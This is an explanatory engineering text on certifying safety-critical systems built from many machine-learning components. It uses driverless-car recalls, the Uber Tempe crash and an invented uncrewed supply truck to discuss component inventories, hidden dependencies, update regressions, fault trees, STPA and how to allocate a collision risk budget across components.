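# Auditing and certifying safety-critical systems built from many machine-learning components

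## What certification asks for and what machine learning changes

A safety-critical system is one whose failure or malfunction can harm people, property or the environment, such as an airliner, a car, a ventilator or a missile. Its builders must provide assurance, meaning justified confidence that the system is safe enough. In many industries, an authority then formally decides whether the system meets stated safety requirements, a decision called certification. The methods for both were developed for machinery and hand-written software. Many newer systems also contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data. A single vehicle may contain several of them, each performing one narrow task and passing its results to others. We call such a system a bundle.

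A vehicle can behave unsafely even when each of its components passes its own test. A December 2025 recall of driverless taxis suggests how. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, told the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that its cars would stop for a school bus with flashing red lights but sometimes drive on before the lights went off. According to the filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the cars had long had a feature that keeps them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes computed that it was impeding the bus and moved off to clear the way. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

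The filing contains no test results, so it does not show that the predictor and the yielding feature had each passed its own test, but both could plausibly have done so. Engineers usually score a predictor on how closely its forecasts match what other vehicles do, and a change that improves the average score can still alter the forecasts for stationary school buses. They can check the yielding feature by confirming that the car moves when it is in the way. Neither check tests the new forecasts and the old feature together near a stopped school bus.

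Waymo's repair, which reached all affected cars by 17 November 2025, gave staying stopped for the bus priority over clearing the way. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA is reviewing whether the update cured the defect, since most of the incidents came after Waymo said it had finished the repair. It is not yet known whether the same interaction caused the later incidents.

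### Hazard, risk and the V-model

A hazard is a condition that could lead to harm, such as a truck moving towards a person its sensors have missed. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a US study of the field as of the end of 2024, uses these terms. No system has zero risk, and the study counts a system as safe when its risk is below the tolerable risk, the level that society accepts for that use. The tolerable risk for the same aircraft differs between commercial and military service.

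Safety engineers list the harms a system could cause, estimate the probability and severity of each, and add safeguards until the risk falls below an acceptable limit. Commercial aviation shows how low this process can bring the risk. At the 2022 accident rate for jets, the committee notes, a person who flew every day would go about 25,000 years before being in a fatal accident.

Certification involves both verification and validation. Verification checks whether the system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specified system is fit for its purpose. For example, a feature that clears the way for buses can pass verification but fail validation at a stop where children are crossing.

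The V-model is the traditional plan for arranging these activities. Down the left branch of the V, engineers work from requirements for the whole system to a design and then to requirements for each component. At the bottom they build the components. Up the right branch they test the components, then the assembled subsystems, then the complete system, checking each against the requirements at the same height on the left. The plan is meant to expose mistakes early, when they are easier to correct. It also covers the school-bus problem of whether unlike components combine into a safe whole, which the National Academies committee describes as a major part of verification and validation. But all of this testing depends on having written requirements on the left branch to test against.

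### How ordinary software earns approval

The Federal Aviation Administration certifies civil aircraft in the United States, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency does so in Europe. Both agencies recognise standards written by industry associations as acceptable ways to comply, but the standards have no legal force of their own, and neither agency prescribes exact engineering practices. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023) describes how an applicant usually breaks the aircraft's functions down into subsystems and assigns each function an assurance level based on how bad its failure would be. Level A, the strictest, applies where a failure would be catastrophic, and the probability of such a failure has to stay below about one in a billion per flight hour.

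For software, the applicant then follows a standard called DO-178C, which centers on traceability. Each requirement must be traceable to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases that check those lines, and the test results. Suppose a warning must sound when fuel drops below a set level. An assessor can find the lines that compare the fuel reading with that threshold, find the tests just above and just below it, and read the results. The assessor should also be able to trace any line of code back to the requirement that explains why it exists. A line with no such requirement is extraneous and should not be there.

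Traceability links each piece of the program to a stated reason, so an assessor can see what the piece is meant to do and check it against that reason. It does not prove that the requirements are the right ones, which is a matter for validation.

### What a learned component changes

The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components in Aerospace Systems* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) includes in a learned component the model, the code that prepares its inputs and the code that processes its outputs. The model contains numbers called parameters, often millions of them, which a training algorithm adjusts to reduce the model's errors on a set of examples. For an image classifier, each example is a picture that a person has labeled.

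Training examples largely replace a written specification in machine learning. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so the specification of a learned component is, as the National Academies committee puts it, its set of training examples. That set is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. Builders have to assume that the correct output for an input between known examples lies between the outputs for those examples. A component can also learn misleading patterns from its examples. One system for telling bears from dogs relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. The committee proposes specifying the data themselves by stating, for each driving scenario, how many examples builders need and along which dimensions the examples must vary, such as the size, colour and speed of other vehicles.

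Another difference is that training almost never removes all errors. The National Academies committee cites an accuracy of 97.0 per cent for a leading classifier on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and compares it with a common requirement of one error in a billion for safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose because the first figure is based on errors per picture, while in aviation the second is measured in failures per flight hour. But the gap is wide enough to matter despite the different units. A classifier that made a thousandth as many mistakes would still mislabel about one picture in 33,000.

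The committee concludes that better models alone will not close the gap and that engineers must design systems that stay within their limit even though their learned components cannot. For example, radar may detect an object that a camera misses. A component can also report how uncertain it is, so that the vehicle slows down for an object it cannot yet identify. This works only if the reported uncertainty is calibrated. If a component gives a probability of 0.99 that a pedestrian is heading for one of a set of places, the pedestrian must go to one of them in 99 per cent of such cases. The next component must also use the number in its intended sense.

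Machine learning weakens traceability most directly, and Durand and colleagues give several reasons. A model may have millions of parameters and use different subsets of them for different inputs, so no one can follow the effect of a single parameter on the result. The parameters are learned from data, not derived from a physical law or written requirement, so an assessor who inspects them finds no stated reason for any value. Some models also build intermediate representations that people cannot interpret.

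Their answer, which reflects work at Xwing, a company developing autonomous flight, is to treat the model as a closed box. The applicant keeps a certification data set that the developers never see, tracks every change to the data, and estimates the model's probability of failure across the operating domain, the conditions in which the system would be approved to operate. They argue that explanations of the model's inner layers may help with debugging but are unnecessary for certification. The National Academies committee disagrees. It wants engineers to be able to see which parts of an image drove a prediction, because a model that has learned a shortcut can look accurate in a test. Who is right depends largely on the test data. If bears stand in snow in both the training and certification sets, a model that relies on snow to recognize bears will pass a closed-box test. If the certification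 set faithfully represents the operating domain, the shortcut will show up as errors.

Builders can never be quite sure that the data used to train or test a model will match the data it receives in use. A difference between the two is called distribution shift. It appears, for instance, when a hospital with many military veterans adopts an imaging model trained on a university hospital's patients. A learned detector can flag unfamiliar inputs or departures from the operating domain, but it also makes errors. Engineers estimate its error rate on unfamiliar cases they already know about, and the National Academies committee points out that nobody can check before deployment whether those cases resemble the ones still to come.

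The study's diagram of a typical self-driving car contains eight computer-vision components, each specialised for particular sensors or detection tasks. They feed modules that merge the data and locate the car on a map, which may themselves be learned, followed by two route-planning components and a controller. Yet most of the committee's findings on engineering practice concern a single component's data, calibration, shortcuts and accuracy across the operating domain. A builder who acted on all of them would have eight well-specified vision components but still not know whether they were safe together. The committee observes that machine-learning researchers had worked almost entirely on components in isolation.

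### Auditing, certifying and where the difficulty lies

Certification is a decision to approve or reject a system, usually made before it enters service. The builder supports the application with evidence, often a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe for a stated use in a stated environment. In an audit, someone other than the builder relies on records to examine and explain what a system does, how its makers built it and why it failed.

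The investigation of a death in Tempe, Arizona, was an audit in this sense. On 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's own driving software struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Investigators at the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the software had computed. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". At each change it discarded her earlier positions, which it could have used to work out that she was crossing, and it mostly predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the neighbouring lane. It placed her fully in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. The software was not the only problem, since the human operator was looking at her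 phone and the investigators also faulted Uber's oversight of its operators.

One obstacle in a case like this is the model's opacity, because nobody can tell from its parameters why the label changed. Another is the interaction between components. The changing labels were serious because each new label erased the history that the path prediction depended on. That dependence sat at an interface, the point where one component's output becomes another's input, including the meaning that designers attach to the output. Engineers call behaviour emergent when the parts produce it together, none of them shows it alone, and it is hard to predict from them.

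Other driverless cars have failed at similar points. In March 2023 a Cruise car ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023), the software had perceived both sections of the bus. When the rear section hid the front one, the software kept predicting the whole bus's movement from the front section, which it could no longer see, and the car braked too late. In April 2026 an unoccupied Waymo car detected flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed, and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Waymo car would have passed a test of detection alone.

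Sometimes even the builder does not assign a fault to one function. Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles in July 2026 because they could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to giving other hazards the wrong priority "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. Waymo's engineers may know more than this short legal document contains, but an auditor who had only the notice could not tell whether to look at perception or at planning.

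The last obstacle is split ownership. Waymo wrote the software in its recalled cars and owned all of them, and its engineers traced the school-bus behaviour to its cause within about six weeks of the first known event. The car in Tempe, by contrast, was a Volvo with Uber's driving system and a Velodyne lidar unit that did the first processing of the laser-ranging data. Volvo's collision-avoidance functions were inactive, by design, while Uber's system was under test. The NTSB account does not blame the lidar unit, but an auditor of such a car may need information from all three firms. A company that buys a trained component as a sealed unit may have neither its training data nor the right to inspect the model.

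We focus here on split ownership and interactions between models. We discuss opacity only where it makes either problem worse, because even a perfect explanation of one model would not show whether eight models are safe together.

### An uncrewed supply truck

The example used throughout is an uncrewed truck that carries supplies between depots, on paved and unpaved roads that it shares with other vehicles and pedestrians. The truck and all figures about it are invented. It has eight learned components. The integrator, the firm that assembles the truck, trained some of them and bought the others from suppliers.

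| Learned component | What it receives | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Camera detector | Camera images | Positions of possible objects in the image |
| Lidar detector | Distances measured by laser | Positions of possible objects in space |
| Object classifier | Detected objects | A label for each, such as person or vehicle |
| Free-space segmenter | Camera images and laser distances | A map of the ground the truck can drive on |
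| Tracker | Detections and labels over time | The path and speed of each object so far |
| Motion predictor | Tracked objects | Where each object is likely to go next |
| Operating-domain detector | Signs of weather, light and road type | Whether conditions are inside the approved domain |
| Trajectory planner | Free space, predictions and domain status | The path and speed the truck should follow |

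Conventional software turns the planned path into steering and braking commands. Suppose that each of the eight learned components passes its own accuracy test. The classifier's test allows a small share of wrong labels. The integrator tested the motion predictor on clean recordings, in which every object kept the same label throughout.

A person walks across the road at dusk, and the classifier's label switches between "person" and "unknown". The wrong labels stay within the classifier's permitted error rate. The tracker starts a new track at each switch, as its designers intended for new objects. These tracks are too short to show any movement, so the motion predictor forecasts that the object will stay at the roadside, and the planner holds the vehicle's speed.

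## Listing the components and what depends on what

An engineer could foresee the truck's failure at dusk by knowing how the tracker handles a changed label and how long a track the motion predictor needs. But those facts may be in documents from two different firms, so the first task in building or judging the case for a bundle is to make an inventory that brings them together.

### What an inventory records

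An inventory has one entry for each learned component. The entry gives the version, so that an assessor can match each test result to the model that produced it. It also names the owner, who can explain or change the model. It describes the training data, inputs and outputs, and lists the consumers, which are all the components that read those outputs. For a component the integrator bought, the entry also states what the supplier will disclose. The table shows three of the truck's eight entries. All the details are invented.

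| Field | Camera detector | Object classifier | Motion predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 4.1 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| Owner | Integrator | Supplier A | Integrator |
| Training data | Images from depot roads | Not disclosed | Tracks computed from the boxes of detector 4.1 |
| Inputs | Images, 10 per second, from cameras 2.4 m above the road | Part of the image around each detection | Position and speed of each object so far |
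| Outputs | A box around each object, in pixels, with a confidence score | One label per object, which may be "unknown" | Positions over the next 4 seconds, in metres |
| Consumers | Object classifier, tracker | Tracker | Trajectory planner |
| Disclosure | Full | Test report only | Full |

The list of components should record more than the file format of each component's inputs and outputs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an interface description cover units, coordinate systems, how long an output stays valid, its uncertainty, and how unknown objects are handled. It also proposes giving the description a version number and updating it along with the model and its training data.

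The first column includes camera height and frame rate because a detector can depend on both. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) installed a published camera-based detector on a vehicle with a different set of five cameras. Even with the correct calibration for the new cameras, it scored only 0.041 for vehicles on a scale from 0 to 1, because its parameters still reflected the height and frame rate of the original cameras. Correcting for both, without retraining the model, raised the score to 0.420. An entry that listed only "camera images" would have been accurate but would not have helped them find the problem.

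The classifier's column does not list its training data. The integrator cannot tell whether Supplier A trained it on the same images as the camera detector, or whether its training images include unpaved roads. Recording this gap at least shows an assessor where tests must supply the missing evidence.

### The models inside Apollo

A driving system can have many more than eight learned components. Peng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *A First Look at the Integration of Machine Learning Models*, searched the source code of Apollo 5.0, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, and found 28 models, which dealt with traffic lights, lanes, obstacles and the future paths of other road users. They do not all run at once. For example, a configuration file selects one of four camera models for detecting obstacles, and different lidar sensors have their own models. An inventory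 of Apollo would have to record which models are active as well as which are installed, since a developer could select an outdated one by mistake.

Apollo joins its models in several ways. The traffic-light detector passes its whole output to one of three models that recognise the light's colour. The lane detector's output helps calibrate the camera, and the software uses that calibration to correct the obstacle detector's results. So obstacle detection depends on lane detection, which is hard to guess from their names. Other models predict where a vehicle will go by combining its past movement with the lane lines.

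Ordinary code connects these models and affects their results. For example, it discards lane detections with a confidence below 0.95 and treats a traffic light's colour as unknown if no colour scores above 0.5. If a retrained model were just as accurate but reported lower confidence, the old threshold would discard more of its correct answers. Many functions also rely on one detailed road map, which the software uses to decide where to look for traffic lights and which lidar points to ignore. Peng and colleagues warn that an outdated map could be a single point of failure.

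They also measured how much of Apollo's code its automatic tests ran. The tests covered 21.5 per cent of the lines and 13.3 per cent of the branches, the points where a program chooses between paths. Coverage was higher in perception, where the developers said they had made an extra effort because so much else depends on it. The figures exclude the models themselves, which Baidu's developers trained and tested separately. The low coverage suggests that the connections between the models had received less attention.

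This description is now out of date. *Moving Forward* (2024), a review of autonomous driving systems, describes Apollo 9.0, which uses a different network for lidar, but the review lists only some of the models. *A Large-Scale Study of Model Integration in ML-Enabled Software Systems* (Sens, Knopp and colleagues, 2024) examined 26 open-source applications by hand, most of them chatbots or tools for images and video. Twenty-three used more than one model, and one used 18. In 15 applications, some of the models were alternatives for the same task, while only seven applications passed one model's output to another. The study found no established pattern for joining models, so an assessor cannot assume that a system's models are combined in a familiar way.

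### Dependencies that a block diagram omits

A block diagram shows which outputs feed which inputs while the system runs. Other dependencies arise during training, in shared software, or on the road.

Components can depend on the same training data. If the camera detector and the free-space segmenter both learned from images without snow, both may fail in snow, so combining their error rates as if the failures were independent could underestimate how often they fail together. *AWML* (2025), a framework for training the perception models of the open-source driving system Autoware, makes sharing data convenient. It keeps common configuration files that specify which data sets to use, so several projects can use the same recordings by using the same file.

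Components may also share a pre-trained network, a model trained on a large general data set that others adapt to their own tasks. Sens and colleagues found that 41 per cent of 2,928 open-source machine-learning projects loaded at least one pre-trained model from a public collection. Two of the truck's suppliers could start from the same network without knowing it, and any weakness in that network could then affect both components. Sometimes two functions share a network while the vehicle is running. *Scalpel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a lidar model that supplies one set of features to trajectory prediction and another to object classification.

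Zou and colleagues focused mainly on the software that runs trained models on a vehicle's computer. They generated test models, ran each one in both the training software and the vehicle software, and compared the results. They found 16 crashes and 21 faults that produced invalid or inconsistent numbers in Apollo's vehicle software, and nine crashes and 16 such faults in Autoware's. Developers had confirmed 10 of the Apollo crashes. The test models were artificial, so the results do not show that any deployed model fails. But all the models on a vehicle may depend on this software, so one fault in it could make several components fail at once, which is called a common-cause failure. The inventory should therefore also record the software's version.

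A model may also be trained on another model's output. The truck's motion predictor was trained on tracks that the tracker computed from detector 4.1's boxes. The diagram of the running system shows the link from detector to tracker to predictor, but not that the predictor's parameters depend on version 4.1 of the detector.

A dependency can also pass through the physical world. When Zhu and colleagues trained a planner further on recordings of human driving, one of its inputs was the car's current acceleration. This showed whether the driver had begun to brake, so the planner learned to slow down when the car was already slowing down, without needing to use the images of the road. In use, however, there is no driver to brake first. The researchers exposed the shortcut by changing the acceleration input while keeping the images fixed. They then set acceleration to zero in half of the training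 examples and added noise to it in the rest. An integrator can test any suspected dependency the same way, by changing one signal, holding the others constant and recording which outputs change.

### Entanglement, correction cascades and undeclared consumers

Many of the terms engineers use for these problems come from *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), which draws on experience at Google. Its central idea is entanglement. A model learns how much to rely on each input in light of all the others, so changing one input can alter the best use of the rest. Sculley and colleagues summarise this as "Changing Anything Changes Everything" and apply it to training settings and data selection as well as inputs.

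A correction cascade begins when a team needs a slightly different version of an existing model and trains a second model to adjust the first one's output. Suppose Supplier A's classifier mislabels people in dust as "unknown". The integrator cannot retrain the sealed component, so it trains a small corrector that changes some "unknown" labels to "person". When the supplier later fixes the dust problem, the corrector starts changing labels that were already right. With several such layers, improving any one can make the whole system worse, so the owners may have to leave known faults in place. Split ownership makes a corrector especially tempting because it may be the integrator's only possible repair.

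An undeclared consumer is a component that reads another component's output without the knowledge of the team that owns that output. An engineer working on the truck's operating-domain detector might notice that the camera detector finds fewer objects in fog, and use a low object count as a sign of fog. If the camera team then improves detection in fog, the operating-domain detector becomes less likely to report fog, and the truck may keep driving in conditions outside its approval. Sculley and colleagues recommend access restrictions, so that a team must register as a consumer before its component can read an output.

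"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" describes hidden feedback loops, in which two systems affect each other through the world. For example, an error in one firm's stock-trading model can change the prices that another firm's model uses. Two supply trucks that meet on a narrow road could form a similar loop. Each truck's predictor has to forecast movements that the other truck's planner produces, so a new planner changes what the predictors must forecast, even if the predictors stay the same.

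### Bills of materials for AI

Ordinary software has a standard inventory, the software bill of materials, which lists the packages in a product and their versions. When someone discovers a flaw in a package, a company can look up which of its products contain that package. AI bills of materials extend the list to models and data sets. CycloneDX, a format from the OWASP Foundation, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, both have fields for a model's supplier, version, type, training data sets and measured performance.

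A complete bill of materials for the truck could show that two suppliers had used the same data set or started from the same pre-trained network. But most of the AI-specific fields are optional, and a supplier can leave them blank to keep its training data secret. Even a full bill mainly lists parts and their origins. It would not normally include what the tracker infers from the height of a box, or the fact that the operating-domain detector counts detections. It would also omit the feedback loop between two trucks on a narrow road. An integrator can start from the bill, but has to add which components use each output, what each output means, and any feedback loops.

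The list of components and their dependencies is hard to keep up to date with ordinary tools. Sens and colleagues note that version-control systems such as Git, which record every change to source code, are poorly suited to data sets, trained models and training settings. An integrator may therefore know which line of code changed last month but not which images the current detector was trained on.

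### When a better component makes the system worse

Suppose that the integrator retrains the camera detector and version 4.2 replaces version 4.1. The average accuracy rises, partly because the new boxes fit more tightly. All the figures in this example are invented. A person 1.7 m tall stands 68 m away, too far for the lidar to help, and should appear 50 pixels tall in the image. Version 4.1 drew boxes 10 per cent too tall, so its box measured 55 pixels. Code in the tracker estimates distance as

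distance in metres = 3,400 / box height in pixels.

With the old box, the tracker put the person at 61.8 m. The motion predictor had been trained on many such tracks, together with the true positions, and had learned to add about 10 per cent to the distance, so its forecast started from the correct 68 m. Version 4.2 draws a box of 50 pixels, and the tracker now computes the correct 68 m itself. The predictor still adds its 10 per cent and places the person at 74.8 m. If the truck is travelling at 15 metres per second, the 6.8 m error could delay braking by almost half a second.

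The detector and the tracker have both become more accurate, and only the predictor has become worse, although nobody changed it. Its own test may not reveal the problem, because if the integrator saved the test tracks before the update, they still contain distances based on the old boxes, and the predictor passes as before. Sculley and colleagues warned of this kind of failure and suggested keeping a frozen version of the old signal until engineers have checked the new one. The detector could supply old-style boxes to the tracker for a while, but engineers would have to maintain both the old and new versions.

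When an upstream model is replaced, retraining the models that depend on it does not always keep their performance from falling. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, tested a system in which one model estimated depth from a pair of cameras and other models used the result to detect cars and pedestrians. They replaced the depth model with one that had a lower average error, 1.21 instead of 1.28, and retrained every detector. One car detector's score still fell from 39.9 to 38.8 out of 100, and the score of a pedestrian detector of the same design fell from 34.4 to 27.6. With a second design, the car score fell from 33.6 to 32.8, while the pedestrian score hardly changed on one measure and fell by about two points on another.

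The causes differed for cars and pedestrians. The new depth model was more accurate within 20 m but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were. An average over all distances had hidden this change, which affected the detectors that used the depth estimates. The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 m, so the pedestrian detectors should have benefited. But their training examples included distant pedestrians, whose shapes had become noisier, and this probably made it harder to learn what a pedestrian looks like. When the researchers trained on nearby pedestrians only, the new depth model helped both designs, though the first reached only 34.2, about the same as before the upgrade.

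*The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) reports how swapping one object detector for another affected driving, using ten pairs of detectors. When the swap affected braking, it made the result worse 37 to 52 per cent of the time. In a further test on NAVSIM, a driving benchmark, doubling the detector's image resolution changed the plan in about 8 per cent of 12,146 cases, and 62 per cent of the changed plans scored worse. Most of these changes concerned how far the car got. Of the 110 that affected the score for at-fault collisions, 43 per cent were worse, but 110 cases are too few to tell whether the higher resolution made driving safer.

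A release test can miss such harm if it scores a component without letting its output affect the driving. An open-loop test compares a planner's proposed path with a recording, while a closed-loop test moves a simulated car along the path and has the planner plan again from there. *ContinualDrive* (2026) examined 12 series of updates to a planner called PlanTF. Two release rules, each based on a different open-loop error measure, would each have approved six of the final versions, for a total of seven distinct versions. All seven drove worse than the original on every closed-loop measure, although the drop was statistically detectable in only three. Open-loop error did flag four severe failures in another planner, so it can help catch severe failures even though it can't confirm that an update is an improvement.

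Zhu and colleagues found a larger gap between open-loop and closed-loop results. Further training raised their planner's open-loop score from 0.698 to 0.809, but its closed-loop success rate fell from 82.2 to 78.1 per cent and its collision rate rose from 4.4 to 12.2 per cent. They explain that the open-loop score covers the whole planned path, whereas the car drives only the first part before planning again. A small speed error at the start of the path hardly affects the score, but the car repeats it with every new plan, so the errors accumulate.

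### Counting and releasing configurations

If each of the truck's eight components exists in three versions, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible configurations, and testing each for one day would take about 18 years. The integrator can instead approve one baseline, a named set of eight versions, and test departures from it. Sixteen configurations differ from the baseline in one component (eight components with two other versions each). Another 112 differ in two (28 pairs of components with four combinations of other versions each). Testing the first 16 could expose the problem with tighter boxes, but it would miss failures that occur only when two updates are combined.

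The inventory must also record which configuration each truck is running. Otherwise, after an accident, an investigator might examine the latest versions even though the truck involved was running an older predictor. Each change may need legal approval, depending on the rules that apply.

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested a staged release process on a simulated robot arm. Before activating a new version of a skill, the process checks whether other software can still call it, whether the existing safety rules still constrain it, whether its behaviour has drifted, and whether the robot can still stop or return to the old version. The new version then runs in an isolated test, and afterwards in shadow mode, where it processes live inputs without controlling the robot. When the researchers installed every update directly, the rate of unsafe activations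 reached 60 per cent by the sixth round. The staged process had no unsafe activations, but its task success rate was 67.4 per cent, compared with 72.9 per cent for direct installation. The test faults closely matched the four checks, so faults the checks weren't designed for would be a harder test. Returning to the old version after a problem worked in only about 80 per cent of cases.

Forty per cent of the harmful updates showed up only in shadow mode, which suggests that isolated tests are not enough. On the truck, the integrator could feed boxes from detector 4.2 to a second copy of the tracker and predictor, and compare the forecasts with where people went. This would reveal the 6.8 m error before it could affect the brakes. But shadow mode could not show how pedestrians would react to a truck that braked later, because the old version would still be controlling the truck.

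## Turning system hazards into a requirement for each component

An inventory shows which components depend on each other, but not how well each one has to work. To set that requirement, engineers start from the harm they want to prevent and reason back to the components. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) calls this harm a loss. It defines a hazard as a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in its surroundings. In this method, engineers invert the hazard to get a constraint that the system must satisfy. For the truck, the loss is the death or injury of a pedestrian. The hazard is that the truck does not keep a safe distance from a person in or near its path, and the constraint is that it must keep that distance.

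The hazard does not mention any component. "Camera failure" would be a possible cause, and Leveson and Thomas warn that naming causes this early makes analysts overlook others. To find the causes, engineers mainly either build a fault tree, which combines failures of parts, or use system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to look for unsafe commands that can occur even when no part has failed.

### Fault trees

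*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) described fault tree analysis for the US nuclear regulator, and NASA updated it in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002). The analyst writes the undesired event at the top of the tree, asks what could directly cause it, and repeats the question for each cause. An OR gate joins causes that are each sufficient alone, and an AND gate joins causes that must occur together.

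For the truck, the top event is hitting a pedestrian. Below it, an OR gate joins three causes: the brakes do not respond, the planner's computer stops, or the truck does not detect the person. The detection failure has an AND gate below it, because both the camera detector and the lidar detector must miss the person. The analyst can then list the smallest combinations of failures that lead to a collision: a brake failure alone, a computer failure alone, or a failure of both detectors. If the analyst knows the probability of each failure, they can also use the tree to calculate the probability of the collision.

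This tree does not include the dusk crossing, where both detectors found the person but the truck still held its speed. The method directs analysts' attention to parts that fail, and no part failed in that case. An analyst who already knew about the changing labels could still add a branch for them.

### Unsafe commands with no failed part

STPA treats safety as a control problem. After defining the losses and hazards, the analyst draws the system's controllers, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe, and finally why that might happen.

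Leveson and Thomas give the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. Sensors on the spacecraft's legs produced false signals when the legs unfolded. The software treated the signals as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 m above the surface. Engineers knew that the sensors did this, but the software requirements did not mention it. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2024) explains the loss using the controller's process model, its internal picture of what it controls. False feedback made this model wrong, so the controller commanded the engines to stop.

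*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to software containing learned models, lists the ways a command can be unsafe. It may be absent, incorrect, mistimed or out of sequence, or it may last too long or not long enough. The table shows four of these for the truck's braking command.

| Problem with the braking command | How it could endanger a pedestrian |
|---|---|
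| Absent | The motion predictor forecasts that a person will stay at the roadside, so the planner holds its speed |
| Incorrect | The truck brakes too hard on loose gravel and slides towards a person |
| Too late | After the camera detector's update, the predictor places a person 6.8 m too far away |
| Too short | A person passes behind a parked van, the tracker drops the track, and the truck speeds up again |

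The dusk crossing belongs in the first row. The analyst traces the wrong forecast back to the short tracks, and then to the label changes that caused them. This leads to two requirements that an accuracy test of either component would not have produced. The tracker must keep an object's history when only its label changes, and the predictor must not treat a short track as evidence that a person is standing still.

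Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, in less time. Leveson created the accident model behind STPA, and the handbook gives no figures for these comparisons, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The truck and lander cases support the narrower claim that STPA can expose accidents in which no component fails.

STPA does not estimate how often a cause will occur. *RL-STPA* (2026), which adapts it to models that learn by trial and error, describes STPA as a worst-case method. An integrator with a target rate of collisions per hour therefore still needs a fault tree or a similar method. The European Union's approval rules for automated driving systems also support using both methods, since they require a safety concept that covers fault and non-fault conditions.

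### Dividing the allowance

Suppose the authority accepts one collision with a pedestrian per 10 million hours of driving. The truck meets 0.1 hazardous encounters per hour, meaning situations in which it will hit someone unless it reacts. These figures, like all those for the truck, are invented. The allowance per encounter is

10⁻⁷ collisions per hour ÷ 0.1 encounters per hour = 10⁻⁶ collisions per encounter.

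At most one encounter in a million may end in a collision. If a collision requires both detectors to miss the person, the product of their miss probabilities must not exceed 10⁻⁶. If both detectors have the same limit, each may miss the person in at most one encounter in a thousand, because 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶.

The multiplication is valid only if the misses are independent, meaning that the lidar detector is no more likely to miss a person when the camera detector has missed them. Nothing so far shows that the truck's detectors meet this condition.

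The result also depends on the encounter rate. If the truck had 0.2 hazardous encounters per hour, only one in two million could end in a collision. And the calculation assigns the whole allowance to missed detections, leaving none for failures of the brakes, the tracker or the motion predictor.

If the integrator reserved a tenth of the allowance for wrong forecasts, the detectors' limit would tighten only slightly, from one miss in 1,000 encounters to one in about 1,050. But the truck has only one motion predictor, so if a wrong forecast is enough to cause a collision, the predictor would be allowed only one such error in 10 million encounters. No plausible amount of retraining would give the integrator confidence that the predictor met that limit. It would be more realistic to change the design so that a wrong forecast alone could not cause a collision, for example by slowing the truck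 near any person, whatever the forecast.

### Why benchmark accuracy is the wrong unit

The detectors' limit applies to encounters, but a benchmark usually scores individual images or objects. The truck's camera takes 10 images per second, so it photographs the same person many times. Suppose two detectors each miss 10 per cent of the people in a benchmark's images. The first misses each person in one image out of ten, which would hardly matter because the next image arrives a tenth of a second later. The second detects nine people out of ten in every image they appear in, but never detects the tenth, who is wearing dark clothes in front of a dark hedge. Both detectors get the same score, but the second fails in one encounter in ten, which is 100 times the limit.

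Real detectors fall between these extremes. Successive images show nearly the same scene, so whatever hides a person in one image will often hide them in the next.

The risk from a missed detection also depends on distance. At 15 metres per second, the truck travels 7.5 m during a half-second delay and another 22.5 m while braking at 5 metres per second squared, so it needs 30 m to stop. If the camera detector misses a person at 100 m, it has more than four seconds to detect them in later images while the truck can still stop in time. At 10 m, even a correct detection comes too late for the truck to stop. The integrator can therefore learn little about the risk from a benchmark that counts both misses equally.

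Some errors also do more harm than others. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 30 mph does less harm than misreading it as 70 mph. Similarly, the truck would probably brake if the classifier labelled a pedestrian as a cyclist, but might not if it labelled the pedestrian as a bush.

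A better requirement would therefore be that, in at least 999 of every 1,000 hazardous encounters, the camera detector reports the person before the truck comes within 30 m of them. Another step is needed to derive a figure that the model's developers can measure during training.

### From a safety target to a model's miss rate

Agogino and colleagues noted in 2024 that measures of a model's performance do not readily relate to safety objectives. Pai, one of those colleagues, later proposed a way to connect the two in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), using the example of an aircraft emergency braking system. A camera takes images while the aircraft taxis, a neural network checks each image for a "No Entry" sign, and further code determines whether to confirm the sign. The system can then warn the crew. Pai leaves automatic braking out of the analysis.

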